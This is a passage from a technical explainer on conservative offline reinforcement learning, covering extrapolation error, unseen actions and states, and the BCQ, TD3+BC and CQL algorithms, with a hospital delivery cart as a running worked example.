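# Unseen actions and unseen states in conservative offline reinforcement learning

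## Learning from a fixed dataset, and two ways of leaving it

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behavior, such as the treatment histories of hospital patients, the logs of a sales chat or the sensor data of a robot that a person steered. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In the offline setting, it does not act for itself until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), explains that collecting new experience can be expensive, as in robotics, or dangerous, as in medicine and autonomous driving, and that large logs often exist already.

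A program that learns only from a fixed dataset gets no feedback on its mistakes. This matters when it chooses an action that nobody tried in a familiar state, or when it reaches a state that the dataset does not cover at all. Most research in the field has focused on untried actions.

### States, actions and the Bellman backup

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent (the program that acts) is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It then receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability $T(s'|s,a)$ that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims for a high expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps until the reward and the discount factor $\gamma$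 is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35.

Two functions summarize how good things are. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from the state itself, which is the average of the Q-values over the actions that $\pi$ would take there. Q-values at neighboring steps satisfy the Bellman equation:

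$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T,\; a' \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

The Bellman backup turns this identity into a learning rule. It discounts the current estimate for the next state, adds the reward, and moves the estimate for $(s,a)$ toward the result. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value at the next state as that estimate. Actor-critic algorithms get the next action from a separate policy network (the actor), but they train the actor to pick actions to which the Q-network (the critic) assigns high values, so the effect is much the same.

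A hospital delivery cart drives down a corridor, earns a reward of 1 for the step, and reaches a junction. The current estimates there are 10 for going straight and 8 for turning left. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the backup sets the target for the corridor step to $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$.

In the offline setting, all of this has to come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The behavior policy $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced them. It may be a mixture, for example of several human drivers and an older control program, and often nobody can write it down. Its support at a state is the set of actions it gives non-zero probability.

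Many reinforcement learning algorithms are off-policy, meaning they can learn from data that a different policy produced. Running such an algorithm on a fixed dataset, without collecting new data, sometimes works but often fails badly. Levine and colleagues mention one system that learned robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice still improved it considerably.

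### Extrapolation error

Suppose the drivers at the hospital junction always went straight or left, and never right onto the steep ramp. A table of Q-values would have an empty cell for turning right, but a neural network outputs a number for any input, including inputs far from its training data (this is extrapolation). Suppose it outputs 15 for turning right. The backup takes the maximum, so the target for the corridor step becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 15 = 14.5$ instead of 10. One step further back, with the same reward, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 14.5 = 14.05$, where 10 would again be correct. The true value of turning right might be $-20$, but the dataset contains no information about it.

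Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. A mismatch between the data and the policy being evaluated gives unseen state-action pairs unrealistic value estimates. They list three related causes. First, data may be absent, as on the ramp, and the estimate can then be arbitrarily bad. Second, the dataset may hold too few samples of a random transition, so the recorded outcomes don't reflect the true probabilities. Third, the training loss weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the network fits the behavior policy's most frequent actions best, even if the learned policy chooses others.

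Taking the maximum over actions produces overestimates even when the network's errors average zero. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, each with a true value of 5, and the network's estimate for each is independently 6 too high or 6 too low with equal chance. The probability that at least one estimate is 11 is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%. If the best recorded action is correctly valued at 10, the backup will almost always pick an untried action that is half as good.

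Online, the same mistake is close to harmless, and Fujimoto and colleagues point out that it can even help. The agent tries the overrated action, observes a poor result, and lowers its estimate. Offline, the agent can't try the action, so the error stays, and each further backup can pass it to earlier states.

They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, trained without any interaction of its own. There were three setups. In the first, the offline learner used every transition from a million-step training run of another DDPG agent, with heavy random noise added to that agent's actions for wide coverage. In the second, it trained alongside an active agent and learned from the same transitions. In the third, it used a million transitions from an already trained expert. In all three, the offline learner performed much worse than the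 agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With expert data, it soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and failed to learn.

The shared-data setup is the most informative of the three because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, but only one of them had chosen the actions. The gap appeared in every trial.

More data does not reliably fix the problem either. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 result in which SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, was trained offline on data from a simulated running robot. Its real return rose and then collapsed during training, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse. This distinguishes the effect from ordinary overfitting, which more data should reduce.

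### Unseen actions and unseen states

An out-of-distribution action is an action outside the behavior policy's support at a state in the dataset. Turning right at the junction qualifies because the dataset contains the junction. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* that the definition is limited to states in the dataset because training happens only at those states, so an unusual action anywhere else cannot affect training.

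An out-of-distribution state, or unseen state, is one that the deployed agent can reach but that the dataset does not cover. In the notation of Mao and colleagues it is a state $s$ with $d^\pi(s) > 0$ and $d_\mathcal{D}(s) = 0$, where $d^\pi$ is the density of states that the policy visits in the test environment and $d_\mathcal{D}$ is the density in the dataset. For the cart, the ramp is such a state. (With continuous measurements no state ever recurs to the last decimal place. In practice "covered" means that the dataset has similar states close by, and the boundary is a matter of degree.)

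Unseen actions and unseen states cause trouble at different times. A recorded transition supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, so the algorithm has to make up only the next action $a'$ for the backup. Out-of-distribution actions therefore enter the training targets directly. Unseen states do not, because, as Levine and colleagues point out, neither the policy nor the Q-function is ever evaluated during training at a state from outside the data distribution. There is a small exception when a recording stops midway. Its last state then appears only as an $s'$, with no recorded action, so any action the backup uses there is a guess.

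So an unseen state causes problems mostly after training, when the agent reaches it. The ordinary training objective doesn't include that state, but the policy network still outputs some action there as a by-product of fitting other states. Mao and colleagues describe the resulting behavior as "uncontrolled". One strange action can then take the agent further from the data, into states where its outputs are no better.

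A result on imitation, which Levine and colleagues take from earlier work by Stéphane Ross and others, shows how fast errors can compound. Suppose a policy learns from a dataset that gives the optimal action at every recorded state, and it errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could also get correct labels for the states it visits, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, $H^2\epsilon$ is 100, or a mistake at every step, while $H\epsilon$ is 1. This is a worst case, and mistakes accumulate more slowly in many tasks. But the problem arises even with perfect labels and no Q-values, so eliminating extrapolation error in the backup would not remove it.

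### How a deployed agent reaches an unseen state

Mao and colleagues trace unseen states to three origins.

An agent can leave the dataset through its own unsupported actions. When the learned policy turns the cart right at the junction, it takes the cart onto the ramp, where the drivers did not go in their recordings. The hospital has not changed since those recordings were made. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) classify this as a problem of data coverage, distinct from shifts in which part of the environment changes.

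**Random starts and transitions.** The cart may start its day in a wing where no recording began. It may also take an ordinary action in an ordinary corridor, slip on a wet floor, and stop at an angle that no driver recorded.

**Outside disturbances.** Somebody shoves the cart. For outdoor robots, wind does the same job.

A policy that sticks strictly to recorded actions cannot leave the dataset through its own choices. It has much less control over whether chance or a disturbance takes it outside the data, although it can prefer recorded actions that leave a margin, such as driving down the middle of the corridor instead of along the top of the ramp. A good benchmark score for keeping the cart off the ramp under normal conditions therefore doesn't show that a method can cope when someone pushes the cart there. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changes with the part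 of the environment that shifts, and they conclude that good performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness to another.

### Avoidance and cautious action

It is easy to call an agent "conservative" and mean two different things by it.

Avoidance means choosing actions at familiar states that keep the agent from entering unfamiliar ones, as when the cart at the junction goes straight. The agent makes this choice at a state the dataset covers, where at least some of the available actions have been recorded. One of the objectives Fujimoto and colleagues set for a policy is that its actions "lead to states where familiar data can be observed".

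A cautious action is one the agent chooses in an unfamiliar state to limit the worst plausible outcome. The cart, already on the ramp, might brake, switch to a default known to be safe, or call a member of staff. To do so, the policy network has to output an action such as "brake" for an input unlike anything it trained on.

An agent can avoid unfamiliar states without acting cautiously once it reaches one, or act cautiously there without avoiding them. Suppose a cart reaches a junction where turning right leads to an unfamiliar ramp. It may never turn right by itself, yet accelerate if somebody pushes it onto the ramp. Another cart might constantly wander onto ramps and stop on every one. Pessimism usually means estimating low values for unfamiliar states. This makes turning right look worse than going straight, but it does not obviously help the cart choose an action on the ramp, where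 every available action may look equally bad. The rest of the subject divides into these two problems, and evidence that an agent avoids unfamiliar states should not count as evidence that it acts cautiously in them.

### Four standard algorithms

Four algorithms from 2018 to 2021 dominate the teaching of the subject, and all of them aim at the untried action.

- Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in the same work as the term extrapolation error, trains a generative model to propose actions resembling the recorded ones and picks among the proposals by Q-value.
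- TD3+BC, by Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu, takes an existing actor-critic algorithm (TD3) and adds a penalty when the policy's action departs from the recorded one.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pushes down the Q-values of actions that the policy might favor and pushes up those of recorded actions.
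- Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Ilya Kostrikov and others, learns its values from recorded actions alone and then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the better ones.

BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL are old by machine learning standards, but they remain the reference points. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches each under its own heading, next to newer approaches such as diffusion policies. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses TD3+BC, CQL and IQL as baselines and calls them "canonical", and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compares BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC on an industrial control problem. Bista also warns that offline training does not guarantee safe deployment and that safety constraints need explicit treatment.

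Unseen states have received less attention than unseen actions. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) noted that restricting the policy can implicitly mitigate the problem of unseen states, but that few methods handled them explicitly during training. Three years later, Mao and colleagues still called the problem underexplored. The four algorithms can protect against unseen states only indirectly, through how they treat actions at recorded states. BCQ and TD3+BC act on the policy, while CQL and IQL act on the value function.

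## Restricting the policy to recorded actions: BCQ and TD3+BC

BCQ and TD3+BC keep the Bellman backup mostly intact and limit the actions the policy can feed into it. If the policy never proposes the ramp at the junction, the network's unfounded value of 15 for it never enters a training target. BCQ filters the candidate actions, while TD3+BC uses a penalty.

### The rule in a table of Q-values

The idea is easiest to see when there are few enough states and actions to list. Fujimoto and colleagues analyze a tabular version, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQL), which is ordinary Q-learning with a narrower maximum:

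$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'\ \text{s.t.}\ (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the maximum covers only the actions that the dataset contains at $s'$. At the junction, those actions are going straight (10) and turning left (8). The maximum excludes the empty cell for the ramp, so the target for the corridor step stays at 10.

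The maximum can be taken at a state only if the dataset contains at least one action recorded there. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore require the dataset (the "batch") to be coherent, meaning that every next state $s'$ in it must also be the starting state of some recorded transition, unless the episode ends there. A recording that stops midway can break this condition by leaving its last state with no recorded action.

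They call this condition trivial for data collected in trajectories, which is true if every trajectory runs to a real ending. In their own robot simulations, episodes also stop at a time limit. They rightly don't count that as an ending, but it leaves the last state of such an episode without a recorded action. (The full BCQ algorithm gets around this, because its generator supplies an action for any state.)

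A policy is batch-constrained if every state-action pair it can reach is in the dataset. In a deterministic environment, one recorded transition shows exactly what an action does in that state, so the dataset determines the value of such a policy with no extrapolation error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that no other policy can be evaluated without extrapolation error for every possible reward function. If the dataset is coherent and contains the start state, at least one batch-constrained policy exists, and BCQL converges to the best one under standard conditions on learning rate and sampling.

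From any state in the dataset, that policy does at least as well as the behavior policy. It can do better by joining parts of different recordings, such as one driver's fast route to the junction and another driver's fast route from there. The argument is weaker in a random environment, because the recorded frequencies may not match the true probabilities and an ordinary action may lead to a state outside the dataset.

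### How BCQ picks an action

Steering angles are continuous, so the dataset almost never contains the exact action under consideration, and the rule needs a notion of closeness to recorded behavior. BCQ learns one with a generator, a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, its encoder takes a recorded state and action and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution. Its decoder takes the state and a random code $z$ from that distribution and reconstructs the action. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a term that pulls the encoder's distribution toward a standard normal. Because of this second term, the decoder can be used alone after training. Given a state and a code from a standard normal, it outputs an action of the kind the drivers took there.

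To act in a state $s$, BCQ goes through three steps:

1. It draws ten codes, clips each component to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and decodes them into ten candidate actions. The clipping limits generalization beyond the recorded actions.
2. A perturbation network $\xi$ shifts each candidate by at most $\Phi$ in each dimension.
3. A Q-network scores the shifted candidates, and BCQ executes the one with the highest score.

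In symbols, with $n = 10$ candidates $a_i$ from the generator:

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_i + \xi(s,a_i,\Phi)} Q\big(s,\, a_i + \xi(s,a_i,\Phi)\big)$$

BCQ trains the perturbation network to shift actions in ways that raise the Q-value, so it can reach nearby actions without drawing very many samples from the generator. With one candidate and no perturbation ($n = 1$, $\Phi = 0$), BCQ copies the generator. With very many candidates and a wide $\Phi$, it approaches ordinary Q-learning over all actions, including its extrapolation error. When Fujimoto and colleagues widened $\Phi$ on expert data, returns dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

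### BCQ's backup and its two Q-networks

The backup runs the same procedure at the next state, with one addition. BCQ has two Q-networks, and for each candidate it blends their estimates, with more weight on the lower one:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{i}\left[0.75 \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + 0.25 \max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\right]$$

Suppose the networks estimate 10 and 9 for going straight, and 15 and 6 for turning left. The blended value is $0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 10 = 9.25$ for going straight and $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 15 = 8.25$ for turning left. The backup therefore uses 9.25, even though turning left has the higher average, 10.5 against 9.5.

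The blend can penalize rare states but not unseen ones, because the backup only evaluates next states $s'$ that occur in the dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that it penalizes both and steers the policy toward familiar states, which is too strong a claim for unseen states. After training, BCQ ranks candidate actions with a single Q-network and does not use the blend.

The blend also relies on the two networks disagreeing where data are thin, and one of Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments gives reason for doubt. On expert data from Hopper, they trained ensembles of four and ten Q-networks and a policy that sought the actions on which the ensemble agreed most. Neither ensemble kept the policy close to the expert's actions, although the value estimates became steadier. BCQ has only two networks, and they share the same training targets, so their disagreement is probably an even cruder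 signal.

BCQ's benchmark results were nonetheless strong for 2018. Fujimoto and colleagues tested it on the three Hopper-style setups where DDPG had failed and on a fourth with imperfect demonstrations, which consisted of 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with heavy noise otherwise. BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or beat the behavior policy in every task, and it used one set of hyperparameters. But plain imitation did better on clean expert data.

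With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, sometimes became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. The suspected cause was that its generator had started to output actions unlike those in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up that Fujimoto co-wrote, reported that with data from a single behavior policy, the existing offline algorithms did not outperform that policy.

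### TD3+BC: a penalty in the actor's objective

BCQ needs four networks, one of them a generative model that can itself go wrong. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how small a change would make an existing online algorithm work offline. They started from TD3, which has two Q-networks. TD3+BC inherits its critic target, which *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives as:

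$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big), \qquad a' = \pi(s')$$

(TD3 also adds a little clipped noise to $a'$.) Nothing in this target refers to recorded actions at $s'$. All the restraint has to come from the actor, whose objective gains an imitation term, known as behavior cloning (the "BC" in the name):

$$\pi = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|Q(s_i,a_i)|}$$

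The denominator in $\lambda$ is the average absolute value of the Q-values in the current mini-batch, and it is there because the two terms have different scales. If actions range from $-1$ to 1, the squared distance is at most 4 per action dimension, while Q-values grow with the rewards. Without the normalization, multiplying all rewards by ten would reduce the relative weight of the imitation term by a factor of ten. Normalizing means one value of $\alpha$ can work for many tasks. Fujimoto and Gu used $\alpha = 2.5$ throughout, after tuning it on two Hopper datasets.

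The only other change in TD3+BC was to normalize each state feature by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. This improved results on many of the robot tasks but worsened them on a set of maze tasks.

### How the weight moves the chosen action

The drivers may have steered differently at the same spot, and the imitation term then averages over all of their actions. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, prove that this average equals the squared distance to the mean recorded action, plus a constant that the actor can't influence. For a fixed critic and a one-dimensional action within its limits, setting the derivative of the actor's objective to zero gives

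$$\pi(s) = \bar{a}(s) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{g}{\overline{|Q|}}$$

where $\bar{a}(s)$ is the mean recorded action, $g$ is the slope of the Q-value with respect to the action at the chosen point, and $\overline{|Q|}$ is the average size of the Q-values.

Suppose steering ranges from $-1$ (hard left) to 1 (hard right). In one stretch of corridor, the drivers steered 0 on average, the average Q-value is 100, and the critic's estimate rises by 20 per unit of steering to the right. The actor steers 0.1 with $\alpha = 1$, 0.25 with $\alpha = 2.5$, 0.4 with $\alpha = 4$, and 1 with $\alpha = 10$.

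By the same formula, if extrapolation error makes the slope 80 instead of 20, the default weight of 2.5 is already enough to produce a hard right turn. The imitation term penalizes departures from the data, but a large enough error in the critic can outweigh that penalty.

Pulling the actor toward the mean action can also be a poor way to keep it close to the data. Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of the corridor, and half the drivers steered $-0.6$ to pass it on the left while the other half steered 0.6 to pass it on the right. The mean is 0, which leads straight into the pillar. The average penalty is 0.36 for steering 0 but 0.72 for steering 0.6, as half the drivers did. Only the critic can keep the actor off the pillar, and its estimate for steering 0 is an extrapolation because nobody did that there. BCQ's generator can in principle propose both $-0.6$ and 0.6 and let the Q-network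 choose between them.

Small changes to the weight $\alpha$ have little effect on performance, but large increases lower it sharply. Fujimoto and Gu found practically no difference between $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = 3$, but some losses on a subset of tasks at 1 and 4. Choi and colleagues tested a much wider range on nine robot datasets. The average normalized score (0 is roughly a random policy, 100 an expert) was 66.6 for weights up to 3, 41.9 for weights above 3 and up to 20, and 19.3 for weights above 20 and up to 80. In the highest range, two thirds of the combinations of task and weight scored below 20. Most of TD3+BC's offline performance therefore depends on keeping the imitation term strong.

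Choi and colleagues also trained a chain of four actors. The imitation term ties only the first actor to the recorded actions, and each later actor stays close to the one before it. The first actor supplies the actions for the backup, and only the last one acts after training. At settings equivalent to weights between 3 and 20, the chain averaged 79.9, against 41.9 for plain TD3+BC. In a smaller diagnostic, the first actor stayed closer to the recorded next actions than TD3+BC's actor did, while the last actor ended up further from them than TD3+BC's actor.

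This suggests that closeness to the data matters more in the backup than in the final policy, which would fit the view that extrapolation error builds up through the training targets. The evidence is indirect, though, because Choi and colleagues did not measure whether either critic was more accurate. In a control, they tied every later actor to the first one instead of to its predecessor. Results improved on some tasks and worsened on others, so the chaining itself may not be what helps.

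### Benchmark results and later standing

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, using three simulated robots with five datasets each, ranging from random to expert behavior. TD3+BC's scores summed to 979.3, compared with 974.6 for Fisher-BRC, a more elaborate method from the same year, 764.3 for CQL and 595.3 for plain imitation. Fujimoto and Gu note that the public CQL code they ran scores lower than CQL's published results. TD3+BC took 39 minutes to train, Fisher-BRC a little over two hours, and CQL more than four.

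TD3+BC did poorly on the larger mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. It scored 78.6 and 71.4 in the two small mazes, 10.6 and 3.0 in the medium ones, and essentially zero in the large ones. On a half-random, half-expert dataset for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it scored 28.8, while CQL scored 100.3. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the expert data for that robot is hard to imitate. Pulling the policy toward an average of random and expert actions might also contribute, but it can't fully explain the low score, since the same kind of mixture gave scores above 100 on the other two robots.

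TD3+BC has lasted better as a baseline than BCQ. In 2023, Tarasov and colleagues called it a "de-facto standard baseline" in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their extension of it, ReBRAC, adds several newer design choices, and they report that it achieved the best results on 51 datasets among methods that don't use ensembles. In 2026, Choi and colleagues built their experiments on TD3+BC and mentioned BCQ only as related work. The 2026 comparisons on Peng's Q(λ) and on the warehouse both include TD3+BC, but only the warehouse study includes BCQ. These choices show which method researchers now want to beat, but they don't establish which of the two performs better.

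### Recorded states in training, any state in deployment

The table lists every trained part of BCQ and TD3+BC, the states over which its loss is averaged, and the actions that enter it.

| Method | Trained part | States in the average | Actions that enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Generator | Recorded $s$ | Recorded $a$ |
| BCQ | Perturbation network | Recorded $s$ | Generator's proposal plus the shift |
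| BCQ | Q-networks | Recorded $s$, with targets at recorded $s'$ | Recorded $a$ at $s$; ten shifted proposals at $s'$ |
| TD3+BC | Q-networks | Recorded $s$, with targets at recorded $s'$ | Recorded $a$ at $s$; the actor's action at $s'$ |
| TD3+BC | Actor, Q-value term | Recorded $s$ | The actor's action |
| TD3+BC | Actor, imitation term | Recorded $s$ | The actor's action and the recorded $a$ |

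Now somebody pushes the cart onto the ramp. BCQ follows the same procedure as before. The generator decodes ten codes into ten candidate actions, the perturbation network shifts them, and the Q-network picks one. But the decoder learned what drivers do in corridors, so its proposals on the ramp are extrapolations, and so are the shifts and the scores. The limit $\Phi$ still keeps each action close to the generator's proposal, but that proposal no longer represents anything a driver did. Clipping the codes doesn't help either, because the state is unfamiliar.

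TD3+BC is even simpler at this point. The actor maps the state to an action in one pass, without using the Q-networks. The imitation term has no target on the ramp because the dataset has no recorded actions there, and the Q-value term was never evaluated there.

Rescaling the state features can make the input more extreme than the physical situation. Suppose the corridors are nearly flat, and the measured tilt has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees over the dataset. On a ramp of 8 degrees, the actor receives a rescaled tilt of about 79, when almost every value it saw in training lay between $-3$ and 3.

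Fujimoto and Gu offer some evidence that this matters in practice. They looked at the worst of ten test episodes for each finished policy. Policies trained online with TD3 performed consistently across episodes, while all the offline methods, including TD3+BC, had episodes far below their own average. TD3+BC's policy is deterministic, so random action choices can't explain its spread. They hypothesize that the offline policies generalize poorly to states the data did not cover. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the bad episodes began with a departure from the data, and value errors at recorded states could produce a similar pattern.

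## Restricting the value function: conservative and implicit Q-learning

BCQ and TD3+BC let the Q-network output 15 for the ramp and then try to keep the policy from choosing it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimate during training, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) does not correct the estimate but never uses it.

### The conservative loss, term by term

Kumar and colleagues start from the ordinary training loss, which is the squared gap between the Q-value of a recorded action and its Bellman target $y$. To this they add a term that lowers the Q-values of actions drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu(a|s)$, for example the actions that the current policy favors:

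$$\min_Q\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In a table of Q-values, setting the derivative to zero gives the result for every recorded action:

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

Here $\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is the share of the recordings at $s$ in which the driver took action $a$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\mu$ picks actions exactly as often as the drivers did, every recorded action is valued 1 too low. If $\mu$ picks an unrecorded action, there is no squared-error term to counter the penalty, so the action's value keeps falling.

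Lowering the recorded actions is mostly a waste, since the data already say what they are worth. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average Q-value of the recorded actions, which pushes those values back up:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

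The table solution becomes $y - \alpha(\mu/\hat\pi_\beta - 1)$. If $\mu$ matches the recorded frequencies, the push down and the push up cancel. An action's value ends up too low if $\mu$ picks it more often than the drivers did, and too high if $\mu$ picks it less often. Single Q-values can therefore now exceed the truth, and the lower bound that Kumar and colleagues prove covers only the policy's average value at a recorded state.

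The push up makes a large difference to the estimates. On three Hopper datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared the return each version predicted for its policy with the return the policy earned. With the push down alone, the predictions were too low by 151, 23 and 157. A version with both pushes was too low by 43, 11 and 7. Taking the lower of two Q-networks, with no penalty, gave predictions too high by millions or more.

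It remains to choose $\mu$. The obvious target is whatever distribution currently exploits the Q-network most, so Kumar and colleagues let $\mu$ maximize the average Q-value, plus a bonus for its entropy (a measure of how spread out it is). The solution is $\mu(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over all actions. Its logarithm is $\log\mu = Q - \log Z$, so the average Q-value plus the entropy comes to $\log Z$, and $\mu$ drops out of the loss:

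$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum. It lies between the highest Q-value and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The penalty is therefore roughly the gap between the highest Q-value and the average Q-value of the recorded actions.

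### Three actions at the junction

Suppose the drivers went straight in 75% of the recordings at the junction and turned left in 25%. The Q-network gives 10 for straight, 8 for left and 15 for the ramp on the right. The log-sum-exp of these values is 15.01 and their average over the recorded actions is 9.5, so the penalty is 5.51.

The penalty's slope with respect to each Q-value is the action's weight in $\mu$ minus its share of the recordings. The last column shows how one step of gradient descent on the penalty alone changes each Q-value when $\alpha$ times the learning rate is 1.

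| Action | Share of recordings | Q-value | Weight in $\mu$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.75 | 10 | 0.007 | +0.74 |
| Left | 0.25 | 8 | 0.001 | +0.25 |
| Right (ramp) | 0 | 15 | 0.992 | −0.99 |

Almost the whole push down lands on the ramp, because its estimate is the highest. Once the ramp's value has dropped to 5, its weight in $\mu$ is only 0.006, and the push is less than a hundredth as strong. In a table it would go on falling forever, but more and more slowly. (A neural network shares its parameters across actions and states, so the decline also depends on what else the network has to fit.)

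For the two recorded actions, the squared error limits the push up. With $\alpha = 1$ and fixed targets of 10 and 8, the values settle at about 9.9 for straight and 8.3 for left, which slightly overvalues left. The backup into the junction now uses 9.9 instead of 15, and the target for the corridor step is 9.91, close to the correct 10.

Steering angles are continuous, so CQL can't add up $e^{Q}$ over all of them and instead estimates the sum from a sample of actions. The estimate gets noisy when an action has many dimensions, as with a 24-joint robot hand. Kumar and colleagues also tried a variant that avoids this problem by comparing against the previous policy. In one hand task with human demonstrations, the variant scored 55.8 and the log-sum-exp form scored 37.5, but in a medium-sized maze, the variant scored 4.6 and the log-sum-exp form scored 61.2.

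CQL puts no constraint on the policy. The actor trains as in SAC, learning to choose actions with higher estimated Q-values at recorded states. Only CQL's lowering of the estimates for unseen actions keeps the actor from favoring actions whose values would otherwise be overestimated.

### Why the penalty covers only recorded states

Both parts of the penalty use states from the dataset. Kumar and colleagues justify this by saying that "the Bellman backup never queries the Q-function on out-of-distribution states", meaning that it never evaluates the function at those states. They concede that the policy "may suffer from state distribution shift at test time", which no term in CQL addresses.

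Training can ignore unseen states because no target uses their values, so errors in those values can't spread. This doesn't show that the values are right or that the policy will act sensibly in those states.

Even during training, the claim holds only if the dataset is coherent, meaning that every non-terminal next state $s'$ also appears as a starting state $s$. The backup reads values only at next states recorded in the dataset, but the loss trains Q-values at starting states. Fujimoto and colleagues require coherence for BCQ, and a trajectory cut off before it reaches a terminal state breaks this condition.

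### Where a recording stops

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for simulated environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination depends on the state, as when the cart crashes or completes its delivery. No reward can follow, so the value after termination is 0. An episode is truncated when time runs out. The cart could have kept earning rewards, so the learner should use an estimate of the final state's value.

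Suppose the cart circles an endless corridor and earns 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every state has value $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and the correct target for every step is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. One recording stops because the hour is up. A program can handle the recording's last step in three ways, and each can go wrong.

Treating the stop as a real ending makes the target 1 instead of 10. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a study of walking robots that learn online, describes the resulting bias, in which the critic leaves out the future value at endings that were not real.

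**Using the last state's value.** *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends including the last state's value in the target for online learning, where the agent will pass through similar states again and can correct a bad estimate. In an offline dataset, no recorded action starts from the last state, so no squared error trains its Q-values. If the network outputs 15 there, the target for the preceding action is 14.5, and no data at the last state corrects the estimate.

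**Dropping the last step.** This sounds safe, but it moves the problem one step earlier.

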